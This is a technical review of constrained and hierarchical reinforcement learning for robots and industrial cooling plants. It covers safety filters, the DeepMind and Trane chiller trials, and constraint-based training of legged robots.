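### Two proposals that combine constraints and hierarchy

Lu and colleagues avoid dividing the budget by training only the lower level. Their method, CoSHRL, works as follows:

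1. RL trains a worker to travel between nearby points by the shortest route, without regard to cost.
2. Neural networks learn how long these short trips take and how their costs are distributed.
3. A search algorithm grows a tree of waypoints from the start towards the goal. It adds a link only if the total cost of the path so far stays within a CVaR limit.
4. The worker follows the waypoints on the shortest permitted path.

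The search checks the running total, so one leg can use most of the budget if the others need little. Engineers can also change the limit without retraining the worker.

The main tests were a two-dimensional maze, where the robot was a moving point, and a maze seen through first-person images. Each step inside a hazard added 1 to the cost. In the first maze, CoSHRL reached the goal almost every time, while two flat constrained methods almost never did. With cost limits of 4, 7 and 10, CoSHRL exceeded the limit in 4%, 6% and 6% of runs. In the image-based maze, the limits were 0, 4 and 8, and it exceeded them in 2%, 4% and 5% of runs.

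It did less well with random costs and a strict limit. The worst 10% of runs had an average cost of 12.1, above the limit of 10. Lu and colleagues attribute this to approximations in the learned cost distributions.

The method also combines the distributions as though the costs of different legs were independent. This is reasonable in a maze where each cost is drawn separately, but in a real building a wet floor may be slippery on every leg. The proof that the search eventually finds the best permitted path assumes accurate distance estimates, and the method as a whole relies on a worker that reliably reaches its waypoints. Both assumptions are less likely to hold for robots with slipping wheels or delayed sensors than in these mazes.

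Cipollone and colleagues instead use constraints to make options match a coarse model of the task. They divide the state space into regions, such as the rooms of a building, and the model describes how the robot can move between them. A move in this model is *realizable* if some option can reproduce it on the detailed system with nearly the predicted reward and probability of reaching the next region. The algorithm trains each option by solving a CMDP, maximising reward inside a region subject to a minimum discounted probability of leaving by the intended exit.

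These constraints make the options fit together, but they don't limit damage. Engineers could add a safety constraint to each region's CMDP, but they would again have to divide any limit that covers the whole task among the regions.

If the coarse model is also suitably optimistic, the return lost by combining options is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\beta\, n}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\bar\gamma)},$$

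where α and β are the permitted errors in reward and in the exit probabilities, $n$ is the number of regions, and $\bar\gamma$ is the coarse model's discount factor. Take ten regions, γ = 0.99, $\bar\gamma$ = 0.9, no reward error, and β = 0.001, which is an error of roughly 10% in the exit probabilities. The bound is then 1,000, although no policy can earn more than 100. To bring the bound down to 1, the error would have to be about 0.01%. Actual losses may be much smaller, but at realistic errors the bound gives an engineer no assurance.

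The theory also requires a reliable CMDP solver, and the regions and a good coarse model must be known in advance. It assumes that an option stays valid when later options change how the robot enters that option's region, which is a milder form of the manager's problem with outdated experience. The paper proves its results but reports no experiments.

### The industrial chiller study

*Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Dutta and colleagues, 2022), a study largely from DeepMind, comes closest to an industrial use. Chillers wear out and waste energy if a controller switches them on and off too often, but the water temperature needs frequent adjustment. In the study's simulator, a flat policy trained with the DMPO algorithm switched chillers every five minutes.

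The reward had encouraged this frequent switching. It combined scores for low energy use, an acceptable temperature and equal use of the two chillers. The equal-use score is 0 while only one chiller has run and 1 when both have run for the same time. A policy that swaps chillers after five minutes can therefore reach 1 within ten minutes, while one that waits four hours scores 0 for those four hours. Wong and colleagues tried penalising frequent switching, but the policies then had difficulty learning anything useful.

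They split the decisions between two policies instead. The upper policy could switch chillers or hand control for five minutes to four hours to the lower policy, which adjusted the water temperature. The upper policy's reward covered balanced use, the number of chillers running and energy, including the extra energy needed to start a chiller. The lower policy's reward covered energy and temperature.

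The simulated facility had two chillers. One had to run at all times, and the temperature had to stay between 50 and 60°F. Wong and colleagues got the best results by training with a narrower range of 53 to 57°F, so this was another policy that needed a margin. Each test lasted 12 simulated hours.

| Controller | Behaviour in the simulator |
|---|---|
| Flat RL (DMPO) | Kept the temperature within limits but switched chillers every five minutes |
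| Fixed rules | Broke the temperature limits because the water setpoint never changed |
| Two policies, with chiller decisions once an hour | Sometimes ran no chiller and broke the temperature limits |
| Two policies, with learned timing | Used each chiller for a few hours at a time and kept the temperature within limits |

The hierarchy used 10% less energy than flat DMPO and 17% less than the fixed rules, but it earned slightly less total reward than DMPO. Its advantage was more sensible behavior under a flawed reward, which is useful because rewards are hard to write.

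The design doesn't guarantee slow switching, however, because the upper policy can still act every five minutes. A timer that enforces a minimum run time would guarantee it, as the action mask did at the ETA Research Factory. The study didn't test a flat policy with such a timer, so it can't show that two learned levels were necessary. The experiments also used about 14 million processor-core hours, or 1,600 years on one core.

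Wong and colleagues say they had "not yet evaluated this in a real world facility". They left constrained RL to future work, so the temperature limits were only reward penalties. In the live cooling trials, which several of the same researchers reported that year, the upper level was a set of handwritten rules.

### Hierarchies that engineers design

Engineers built layered controllers long before deep RL. A wheeled robot typically has a global planner that finds a rough route, a local planner that follows it and avoids obstacles, and a motor controller underneath. Tang and colleagues report that most commercial navigation systems still rely mainly on such classical software, because learned navigation is less safe, harder to interpret and worse at handling new situations.

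Some research robots have two learned levels. In their survey, Tang and colleagues describe a robot with wheels on its legs that travelled kilometres through cities. A learned navigation policy, helped by a classical planner, directed a previously trained walking policy. Tang and colleagues also mention learned hierarchies for kicking a football and for pushing a heavy block with two robots. But the vast majority of the successes they survey are in short tasks, such as walking at a given speed, which need a hierarchy less.

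*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues, 2025) pairs a slow policy with a fast one on Solo12, a small four-legged robot. The fast policy, which acts 50 times a second, learned by imitating examples of walking and reaching, with an added reward for distinguishable skills. The slow policy acts 10 times a second and selects a movement by sending the fast one seven numbers. Its task was to make the robot walk to a point and touch it with a front foot.

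Stępień and colleagues trained the fast policy first, so that it was stable when the slow policy learned to direct it. They limited the force on each leg to 25 newtons, about the robot's weight, but only while training the fast policy. In one simulated comparison, adding this limit cut the time in violation from 0.66% to 0.04%, even with the slow policy directing the fast one. A limit on instantaneous force suits this arrangement because it doesn't have to be divided between the two policies.

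The researchers tested four versions on the real robot, 20 times each. The average error was between 5.6 and 9 cm, at least about twice the error in simulation, and the robot fell once. Without the force limit, one version tended to jump at the target, and its movements could make the motor electronics fail. When the robot shut down, the researchers repeated the trial, so the published results don't count shutdowns as failures. They reported no force measurements from the hardware. Policies that imitated a dog's movements had worked in simulation, but none could keep the real robot balanced long enough to do the task.

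A strict definition of hierarchical RL requires RL to train both levels. Many systems with a slow planner and a fast controller don't meet it:

| System | Upper level | Lower level | Hierarchical RL? | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO, by Nachum and colleagues | RL | RL, trained at the same time | Yes | Simulated robots |
| Chiller controller by Wong and colleagues | RL | RL | Yes | Simulated plant |
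| Solo12 controller by Stępień and colleagues | RL | RL, trained first | Yes | Robot in a laboratory |
| CoSHRL, by Lu and colleagues | Search algorithm | RL | Only in a loose sense | Simulated mazes |
| Learned gait above a model-based controller | RL | Designed by engineers | Only in a loose sense | Four-legged robots |
| Live cooling trials | Handwritten rules | Learned predictions and a search | No | Two working sites |
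| Planner and controller that both imitate recorded demonstrations | Imitation | Imitation | No | Varies |

The levels of an engineered hierarchy exchange signals that mean the same thing to any controller, such as a waypoint in metres, so engineers can test the planner and the controller separately and replace either one. The seven numbers that pass between the levels of Solo12's controller have meaning only for the fast policy that learned them. If its developers retrain that policy, they will probably have to retrain the slow one too and test the pair again.

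## How deployed systems enforce limits outside the learning algorithm

Engineers can design a controller in levels and have one level, separate from the policy, enforce the limits. This level checks each action the policy outputs before it reaches the motors or valves. It can be anything from a simple range check to a second controller that plans ahead.

| Safeguard | Takes in | Does | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
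| Action bound | The proposed action | Cuts each setting back to a fixed range | An action within the range |
| Action mask | The current state | Removes forbidden options before the policy chooses | The remaining options |
| Shield | The proposed action, sensor readings and sometimes recent history | Tests the action against written rules | The same action if it passes, otherwise a permitted one |
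| Safety layer | The proposed action and current readings | Predicts the readings one step ahead with a learned linear model | The nearest action predicted to stay within limits |
| Control barrier function | The proposed action, the state and a model of the machine | Limits how fast the safety margin may shrink | The nearest action that respects this |
| Predictive safety filter | The proposed action, the state and a model of the machine | Looks for a complete plan that ends somewhere safe | The first action of that plan |
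| Fallback controller | Sensor readings or an alarm | Takes over from the policy | Its own action |

Bounds and masks need no prediction, so they are reliable and take little compute. If a policy outputs a chilled-water setpoint of 55°F and the chiller's maximum is 52°F, the bound changes the setpoint to 52°F. Bounds and masks can enforce limits on the action itself, but not on a quantity that depends on how the plant responds. A shield can limit such a quantity if somebody writes rules that connect it to the action. For the simulated robot studied by Kim and colleagues, for example, one rule forbids a right turn when any distance reading is below a threshold calculated from the robot's shape and largest step.

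### Choosing the nearest safe action

The more elaborate filters solve an optimisation at every step. If the policy proposes $a_{\text{prop}}$ in state $s$, and $f(s,a)$ is the model's prediction of the next state, the filter sends

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \lVert a - a_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(s,a) \in \mathcal{S}.$$

If the proposed action is already safe, it is also the nearest safe action, so it doesn't change. The difficult part is defining the safe set $\mathcal{S}$. Every state in $\mathcal{S}$ must be within limits, and from each one, some action must lead to another state in $\mathcal{S}$. The second condition is needed because the car in the earlier braking example was still within limits when a collision had become unavoidable.

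Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, avoid most of this difficulty by looking only one step ahead. They assume that the effect of an action on each reading $c$ is roughly linear, $c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a$, and train a small neural network to supply the sensitivities $g(s)$. If at most one limit $C$ matters at a time, the solution takes only a few lines of code:

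$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{c(s) + g^\top a_{\text{prop}} - C}{g^\top g}\right), \qquad a^* = a_{\text{prop}} - \lambda g.$$

Suppose the chilled water is at 44°F with a limit of 45°F, and two settings raise it by 0.6 and 0.8 degrees per unit. The policy proposes changes of 1 and 1.5 units, which would bring the water to 45.8°F. The formula gives λ = 0.8 and reduces the changes to 0.52 and 0.86 units, so the predicted temperature is exactly 45°F. The second change is reduced more because that setting has a stronger effect on the temperature.

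Dalal and colleagues tested this layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball in a box and two with a spaceship between walls. For each task, they collected 1,000 episodes of random actions to train the sensitivity network, then trained the policy ten times with different random seeds. With the layer in place, no evaluation episode broke a limit. Penalising the agent for getting close to the walls failed at all six penalty distances they tried, and the best distance differed between tasks with no clear pattern.

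The layer began to correct the ball's motion a tenth of the box's width before the wall. It needed this margin because a one-step filter can't stop a heavy object instantly. Dalal and colleagues also acknowledge that the approach may be intractable in general, because some actions have consequences many steps later. The assumption of one active limit suits a robot that is usually near only one wall, but a plant with 24 limits could have several active at once. Checking every set of three limits would mean solving 2,024 small problems per step.

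### Filters that look further ahead

A *control barrier function* $h(s)$ measures how much safety margin is left, with zero at the edge of the safe set. The filter lets this margin shrink by at most a fraction κ per step:

$$h(f(s,a)) \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(s), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1.$$

For the car travelling at 20 metres per second with maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared, a suitable $h$ is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. At 50 metres, this margin is 50 − 40 = 10 metres. With κ = 0.1 and ten decisions a second, the margin at the next decision must be at least 9 metres. Holding the speed would leave a margin of only 8 metres, so the filter brakes at about 2.5 metres per second squared. The method needs very little computation once someone has found a valid $h$. However, nobody has a formula like this for the average chiller plant.

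A *predictive safety filter* computes the equivalent as it goes. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) sets out the basic procedure:

1. Take the policy's proposed action as the first step of a plan.
2. Search for further actions that keep the machine within its limits and bring it to a small set of states known to be safe indefinitely, such as standing still.
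3. If the search succeeds, apply the proposed action and store the rest of the plan.
4. If it fails, apply the next action of the plan stored earlier.

In the car example, the filter lets the policy hold its speed with 50 metres left, because full braking afterwards would still stop the car in time. With 41 metres left, one more step at full speed would leave 39 metres for a 40-metre stop, so the search fails and the car brakes using its stored plan.

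Later versions change the details. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) plans over progressively shorter horizons after a failed search, until the machine reaches the safe set. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) changes the proposal as little as necessary instead of only accepting or rejecting it, and allows for an uncertain model. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (2021) improves the model from data during operation. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies the idea to a racing vehicle and claims that its filter can keep the vehicle safe under any unsafe control signal.

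### The commercial cooling trials

The controller that DeepMind, Google and Trane ran at two sites used a simpler kind of filter. Every five minutes, Luo and colleagues had it choose 12 settings from 50 readings as follows:

1. Software generated candidate actions that met all 59 limits on the settings. Even a coarse grid would have contained about 10 million combinations, and applying the limits early cut these to about 100,000.
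2. Ten neural networks, trained separately on the same data, predicted the energy each candidate would use. They also predicted the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained readings would reach in the next 15 minutes.
3. The controller discarded any candidate whose average prediction μ, plus one standard deviation σ of the ten predictions, exceeded a limit $u$:
$$\mu + \sigma > u.$$
4. From the remaining candidates it usually took the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a margin for disagreement between the networks.

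With a limit of 45°F, the controller would keep a candidate with a prediction of 44.6 ± 0.3°F and discard one with 44.6 ± 0.5°F. It therefore avoided actions that the networks disagreed about, even when their average prediction was below the limit.

The building management system's own checks and the automatic return to the old rules backed up this filter. The old rules ran the plant by default, and the learned controller took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Either company could also switch the controller off, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

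Luo and colleagues measured the energy savings of about 9% and 13% by comparing hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, leaving out the two hours after each daily handover. The learned controller saved more in cool weather and at low load, when the equipment had spare capacity. Engineers had tuned the old rules before the trials, so savings at an ordinary plant might be larger. The learned controller kept within its limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did.

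Luo and colleagues rejected penalties for violating the 24 limits on readings because it was hard to decide how large the penalties should be. They also ruled out guaranteed hard constraints because weather and other influences are partly random. They settled on a controller that would respect the limits if its predictions were correct, "with further manual tweaks used when necessary".

Those adjustments took considerable time. The facility managers had never needed to express their limits mathematically, and one temperature limit combined six quantities through nested maxima and minima. Some limits contradicted each other and left the controller with no candidate actions. In other cases, the old rule-based controller took sensible actions that the new limits forbade, or the limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The team and Trane relaxed these limits one at a time.

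### Whether this is constrained RL

The cooling controller can reasonably be called constrained RL. Its policy combines the predictions, the filter and the search, so the limits shape every action, and the networks train the next day on the data those actions produce. Luo and colleagues describe this daily cycle as a form of policy iteration, a standard RL procedure that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and the filter is part of the improvement step.

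However, the networks learn to predict readings without reference to any limit. If an engineer changes a limit from 45 to 44°F, the cooling controller needs only one new number in its filter and applies it five minutes later, whereas a policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier needs retraining unless it takes the limit as an input. This mattered in the trials because the team kept revising the limits. The system seems more accurately described as RL with constraints enforced at decision time, but someone counting deployments could defend either description.

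### How close a filter is to MPC

Like a predictive safety filter, MPC searches for a plan that keeps the plant within its limits, applies the first action and repeats. The two differ only in what they minimise. MPC minimises a quantity totalled over the plan, such as energy use, while the filter minimises the distance to the policy's proposed action. A plant that can support a predictive filter already has most of what MPC needs, so its engineers may wonder what the policy adds.

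A model can be good enough to predict whether a system will break a limit without being good enough to optimise the whole operation. For example, a safety filter for a car needs a model of the brakes but doesn't need information about which route is fastest. Bloor and colleagues list discrete choices, uncertainty and strongly nonlinear behaviour as difficulties for model predictive control (MPC). At one of the cooling sites, the numbers of chillers, towers and pumps alone gave 432 combinations per step, or about 10^63 possible two-hour schedules. Good solvers examine only a tiny fraction of these, but the search can still be slow.

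Luo and colleagues chose RL partly because MPC would have required someone to create, validate and maintain a detailed physical model of each building. This is a fair objection, though MPC can also use a model learned from data. Their own approach also took modelling work, since specialists selected the 50 readings from 176 and compiled a few dozen known relationships to test the networks against. The finished controller is structured much like MPC with a learned model and a plan one action long.

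Some systems combine RL with a conventional controller or optimiser, using each for what it does better. Bloor and colleagues describe an RL policy that keeps updating the parameters of an MPC model as a catalyst loses activity, while MPC still controls the process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports the same division of labour in hotel pricing, where a learned policy set a target for the average discount and a conventional optimiser allocated the rooms within that target. If a plant already has a working MPC system, adding RL above it is a much smaller change than replacing it.

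### A six-legged robot with a model-based follower

*Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a walking policy trained with ordinary PPO for a fast hexapod built at the Harbin Institute of Technology. The policy outputs target positions for the robot's 18 joints. A conventional lower-level controller, called the "whole-body follower", converts these into motor torques by solving an optimisation 500 times a second.

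The controller that follows the policy's targets gives top priority to the laws of motion, torque limits and joint limits, followed by matching the targets, keeping the feet from slipping, and keeping the body steady, in that order. It meets each requirement only as far as the higher-ranked ones allow. If a target requires too much torque, the robot follows it only up to the torque limit.

In simulation, each controller attempted a slope ten times and a staircase ten times. Wang and colleagues counted foot slips of more than 4 cm, joint collisions and torques above 20 newton metres.

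| Controller | Top speed (m/s) | Success on slope | Success on stairs | Slips | Collisions | Excess torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based control only | 1.8 | 50% | Failed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Basic RL | 2.2 | 100% | Failed | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| RL trained to adapt to terrain | 2.4 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| RL with the follower | 2.3 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The follower removed most of the hazards with almost no loss of speed. The model-based controller had even fewer hazards, but it also failed on the stairs, and a robot that stops early has fewer chances to slip.

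Wang and colleagues tested the same policy with two followers as the real robot crossed oil-coated plastic film. With the whole-body follower, the robot reached its target speed of 1 metre per second within 0.3 seconds and stayed within its torque limits. With a simple follower that only corrected position errors, it took one second to reach that speed, later slipped badly, and then exceeded its torque limit and knocked its joints together. The policy had trained with the whole-body follower, which may have given that follower an advantage.

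Wang and colleagues call their system a constrained RL framework, but they gave PPO no cost limit. The follower enforced torque limits during training, and the researchers added the rules about slipping only when they put the policy on the robot. They could then adjust a limit and see the effect immediately. For example, when they reduced the hip's range of motion, the robot took quicker steps to maintain its speed, until the range became too small for it to reach that speed.

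### When the filter's model is wrong

A predictive filter can fail when its predictions are wrong. If a wet road reduces the car's braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows from 40 to 50 metres. A filter that still assumes 40 metres will brake too late, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) acknowledges that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail.

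A margin helps if its size reflects the real error. At the cooling plants, the margin was one standard deviation. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with that spread, a candidate at the edge of the filter would still break its limit 16% of the time. A margin of two standard deviations would reduce this to about 2%. The search raises this risk somewhat, because warmer water usually takes less energy to produce. Among 100,000 candidates, the one that uses the least energy is therefore likely to be one whose temperature the networks underestimate.

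Checking for disagreement between networks also fails to catch mistakes they share. Early versions of the cooling model ignored the proposed action and predicted the readings from the current state alone. They could still score well because the old rules had rarely varied their actions, so the historical data showed little of what a different action would do. A filter built on such a model either rejects all 100,000 candidate actions or accepts them all, including any unsafe ones.

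Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. As part of the fix, they trained only on data from the learned controller, although they had about ten times as much from the old rules. In simulation, Dalal and colleagues similarly found that data with less varied actions lowered their model's prediction errors but made the safety layer less effective. Engineers who test a filter's model should therefore check how its predictions respond to the action, because a low average error is weak evidence that this response is correct.

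Simpler faults can be as damaging. The cooling team found some sensors stuck at one value and others reporting in different units from the constraint definitions. A filter that compares a reading of 7°C with a limit of 45°F without converting the units will approve almost anything.

### When no safe action is left

The optimisation may also have no solution. In the cooling trials this usually happened because the limits contradicted each other, and the system could return to its old rules while people resolved the conflict. Few machines can fall back so safely. For example, a legged robot in mid-stride can't switch to a controller that stands still.

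Testing can easily miss situations in which a shield permits no action. Kim and colleagues ran a simulated robot 500 times with each of nine versions of a shield. One version found a permitted action in all 500 runs, but a formal check showed that situations without one still existed.

A filter is no help once a machine has left the safe set if the filter's optimisation has no solution there. Wabersich and Zeilinger add a second optimisation that always has a solution, because it penalises violations of the limits instead of forbidding them. Under their assumptions, it brings the machine back towards states where the original filter works. They demonstrate it on numerical examples, so it is unclear how well it would work on a damaged or badly modelled machine.

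A fallback controller also needs time to take effect. If a tank warms by half a degree per minute and the fallback takes four minutes to reverse the warming, the fallback has to start when the tank is two degrees below the limit to avoid a violation.

### When the filter is too cautious

Filters can prevent violations by preventing useful work. Kim and colleagues gave one policy no distance readings, so it drove blind and collided in 78% of runs. A shield against collisions cut this to zero, but the robot reached its target in only 40% of runs. In the rest it mostly moved back and forth in front of obstacles until time ran out. A rule against repeating the same action in the same place raised success to 47%, and choosing the permitted turn nearest to the proposed one raised it to 69%. (About 1% of runs then ended in a collision, because the distance sensors left gaps.)

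A short planning horizon can have a similar effect. The car needs 4 seconds, or 40 steps, to stop from 20 metres per second. A predictive filter that plans only 10 steps ahead and must end each plan at a standstill will find no valid plan at that speed, and will hold the car to about 5 metres per second even on an empty road. A longer horizon solves this but takes more computation, which matters on a robot that must choose an action every few milliseconds. Kim and colleagues also list computing time as an open problem for their shield.

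### When the policy leans on the filter

A filter that runs during training changes what the policy learns. Suppose a robot earns more reward the closer it drives to a danger zone, and the filter stops it at the edge. Every action the policy proposes beyond the edge is corrected to the same action and earns the same reward, so the policy has no reason to stop proposing them. It may end up relying on the filter at every step, which would keep the robot at the edge, where small errors in the filter's model matter most.

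There is little evidence on how often this happens. Dalal and colleagues filmed several training episodes of the spaceship and saw corrections become rarer as the policy learned to avoid the walls by itself. But the spaceship's target lay away from the walls, so a policy that performed well also stayed clear of the limit. Many industrial machines, by contrast, are most profitable when they operate right at a limit.

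Developers can subtract a small penalty from the reward for the size of each correction. The penalty's weight must again be chosen by hand, but a bad choice now mainly reduces performance, since the filter still enforces the limit. Developers can instead train the policy without the filter and add it afterwards. The policy then can't learn to depend on the filter, but it hasn't been trained with the corrections and may respond badly to them. Wang and colleagues used an approach between these two for the hexapod, and report that constraints added after training can change how the robot moves.

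### Whether a good safeguard makes constrained training unnecessary

If a safeguard enforces the limits whatever action the policy outputs, training the policy to respect them can look like wasted effort. This argument is strong for a cooling plant, where the old rules are always available, a few minutes of warm water do little harm, and engineers can revise a filter's limits in an afternoon. Constrained training would have added multipliers to tune, and the plant would still have needed all the safeguards.

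The best argument for constrained training is that it should make interventions rarer. How much that helps depends on the consequences of each intervention. On a walking robot, an intervention may cause a fall. In a plant, suppose a learned controller saves 10% of the energy, and an operator takes 12 hours on average to switch it back on after each takeover. With two takeovers a week, the controller is off for a seventh of the time and the saving falls to 8.6%. With one a month, the saving stays at about 9.8%. Dalal and colleagues make a similar argument for their safety layer, which would be useful on a real plant because it would make takeovers by a conservative backup less frequent.

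Kim and colleagues' results also show that a safeguard can't make up for a poor policy. With the full shield, their best-trained policy reached its target in 92% of runs, compared with 69% for the blind one. But this supports good training in general, not constrained training specifically. None of these experiments put a constrained policy and an ordinary one behind the same filter and counted the interventions, so the size of any benefit from constrained training is unknown. A policy trained to go right up to its constraint limit might even trigger the filter more often than one trained with a heavy reward penalty.

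The benefit would be easier to obtain if engineers limited how often the safeguard intervenes. The cost would be 1 whenever the safeguard changes an action or takes over, and the limit could be, for example, two a month. The safeguard's log gives the exact cost, and a plant manager can say how many interruptions are tolerable. An average limit is also appropriate, because two takeovers in one week and none in the next are about as disruptive as one in each.

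## Where constrained training has reached hardware

Legged robots are the strongest example of constrained RL working outside simulation. Since 2023, several research groups have used explicit constraints to train walking policies in a simulator, then run them on real robots without further training. The groups mainly wanted to spend less time tuning rewards, but they also wanted to protect the motors.

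### Why engineers adopted constraints here

A walking policy trained only on rewards needs many of them, for speed, posture, smoothness, foot height and so on. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, counted between 6 and 14 terms in earlier controllers, and say that tuning their weights often takes several months. (This team, at the Korean university KAIST, is not the one that tested shields.)

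Limits on torque, joint speed and contact have physical units, so an engineer can often look them up. Kim and colleagues read the torque and speed limits for each robot from its description file. They used the same limit on foot slip, 0.2 metres per second, for six four-legged robots. The weight on torque in the reward, by contrast, ranged from 0.001 to 0.03 across their robots. A rule based on mass gave a starting value for this weight, but they had to adjust it by watching how each robot moved.

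Using constraints still involved some guesswork. The team set the permitted hip angles for Atlas, a humanoid, after watching videos of it walking, and chose some speed limits from logs of earlier training. They did not need safe exploration, which they consider unimportant when a robot trains in simulation.

### Eleven constraints and three rewards

Kim and colleagues use two types of constraint. A *probabilistic* constraint limits the share of time steps in which something unwanted happens, such as the robot's body touching the ground. An *average* constraint limits the mean of a physical quantity, such as the speed of a foot while it is on the ground.

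Probabilistic constraints can still allow many violations. Most of these allowed violations on up to 2.5% of time steps, or 150 a minute at 100 decisions a second. The torque constraint averages violations over 12 joints, so one joint could exceed its limit 30% of the time if the others never did.

The training algorithm adds a *logarithmic barrier* for each constraint to the return:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\big(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\big)$$

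The logarithm falls steeply as a cost nears its limit, which pushes the policy back. The strength of the push is $1/(tm)$, where $m$ is the remaining margin. With $t = 100$, it is 0.01 at a margin of 1 and 1 at a margin of 0.01. The push acts like a Lagrange multiplier but depends only on the current margin, so it doesn't build up a lag.

The logarithm is undefined once a cost exceeds its limit, and an untrained robot breaks many limits at once. The team therefore loosens each limit temporarily to

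$$\max\big(d_k,\; J_{C_k}(\pi) + \alpha d_k\big).$$

If the limit is 25, the current cost is 65 and α is 0.02, the temporary limit is 65.5. As the policy improves, the temporary limit follows the cost down to 25. A single network with several outputs predicts all the costs, which keeps the extra computation small.

A barrier also leaves some of the allowance unused. In simulation, the four-legged robot Raibo had a joint-angle cost of 0.015 against a limit of 0.025. When the researchers made the barrier ten times weaker, the cost rose to 0.023 and the policy broke a different limit, on unwanted body motion. The unused allowance probably helped the policy transfer to the real robot. In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, the real Raibo's costs for joint angle, speed and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all far below 0.025. Those were the three constraints that its sensors could check directly.

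The team trained policies in simulation for seven robots weighing 11 to 135 kg, then tested policies on two of the physical robots. One of the two, Raibo, climbed slippery slopes of about 32 degrees at 1 metre per second, roughly twice the speed reported for an earlier controller.

A comparison by Lee, Schroth and colleagues, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), also supports the approach. Lee's group ran a modified version of the P3O algorithm on a four-legged robot with wheels. P3O applies a penalty proportional to how far a constraint's limit is exceeded, and no penalty below the limit. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, credit the comparison with showing that separating constraints from rewards simplifies training and improves transfer to the robot.

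### Constraints as Terminations

Both methods need extra networks to predict costs and extra terms in the policy update. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, avoid these. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, changes a few lines of a standard algorithm such as PPO:

1. Run the policy in the simulator and collect data as usual.
2. For every step, measure how far each constrained quantity exceeds its limit.
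3. Convert the violations into a termination probability δ.
4. Multiply the step's reward by 1 − δ, and tell the learning algorithm that the episode ended there with probability δ.
5. Update the policy as usual.

The probability comes from

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\max(0,\,c_i)}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right),$$

where $c_i$ is the excess over limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent excess, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest probability the designer allows for that constraint.

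Suppose a joint with a limit of 3 newton metres applies 3.5, the largest recent excess is 2, and $p^{\max}$ is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × 0.5/2, or about 6%, and the policy loses that share of its reward from this step onwards. Ten such steps in a row remove almost half of all later reward. The simulated robot keeps walking, so the policy can still learn to get back within the limit. The method needs rewards that are never negative, because otherwise the policy could gain by ending an episode early.

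The researchers compared four versions in simulation on flat ground, with four training runs each. N-P3O is their own reproduction of P3O.

| Method (simulation) | Total reward | Time with a joint above its torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| Ending the reward at any violation | 0 | No walking learned |
| CaT with the strictest setting for every constraint | 0 | No walking learned |

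The last two probably failed because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit. If every violation cuts off the reward, the policy has no reward to learn from. CaT therefore uses the strictest setting only for collisions and foot forces. For the other constraints, $p^{\max}$ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Chane-Sane and colleagues call these two groups hard and soft constraints, but neither kind guarantees that the finished policy stays within a limit.

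CaT was tested on Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with 160 attempts per version at stairs, a slope and a 24 cm platform. The main version succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, but it often did not attempt to climb the stairs sideways. A version that also treated following the speed command as a constraint succeeded in 91% of attempts, but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. An external motion-capture system supplied the robot's position on a known course, which made the task easier than with onboard sensors.

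It is debatable whether CaT is constrained RL in the CMDP sense. The engineer sets a torque limit in newton metres but no cost limit $d$, so the algorithm sets no limit on how often violations may happen. Their frequency depends on $p^{\max}$, a unitless parameter much like a penalty weight. CaT differs from a fixed penalty because it takes away a share of the reward instead of a fixed amount. Doubling all the rewards would make a fixed penalty half as important but would not change how CaT behaves.

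### What happens without the limits

In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much the limits matter. They trained policies for the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, to follow speed commands over rough ground while using little energy. CaT limited torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, changes in the action, and body tilt. The table gives results from simulation. The violation rate is for the joint and limit with the highest rate, and the energy figure is the work done by the joints divided by the robot's weight and the distance travelled.

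| How training handled the limits (simulation) | Violation rate | Energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 53.4% | 1.53 |
| Conventional reward with many terms | 13.3% | 0.64 |
| Fixed penalties | 1.9% | 0.34 |
| CaT | 0.50% | 0.28 |

Without limits, the policy learned to exploit errors in the simulator, using movements that the real robot could not safely perform. Restoring the limits cut violations by over 99%. Engineers therefore have to apply operating limits during training in simulation, because without them the policy may learn a way of walking that works only in the simulator.

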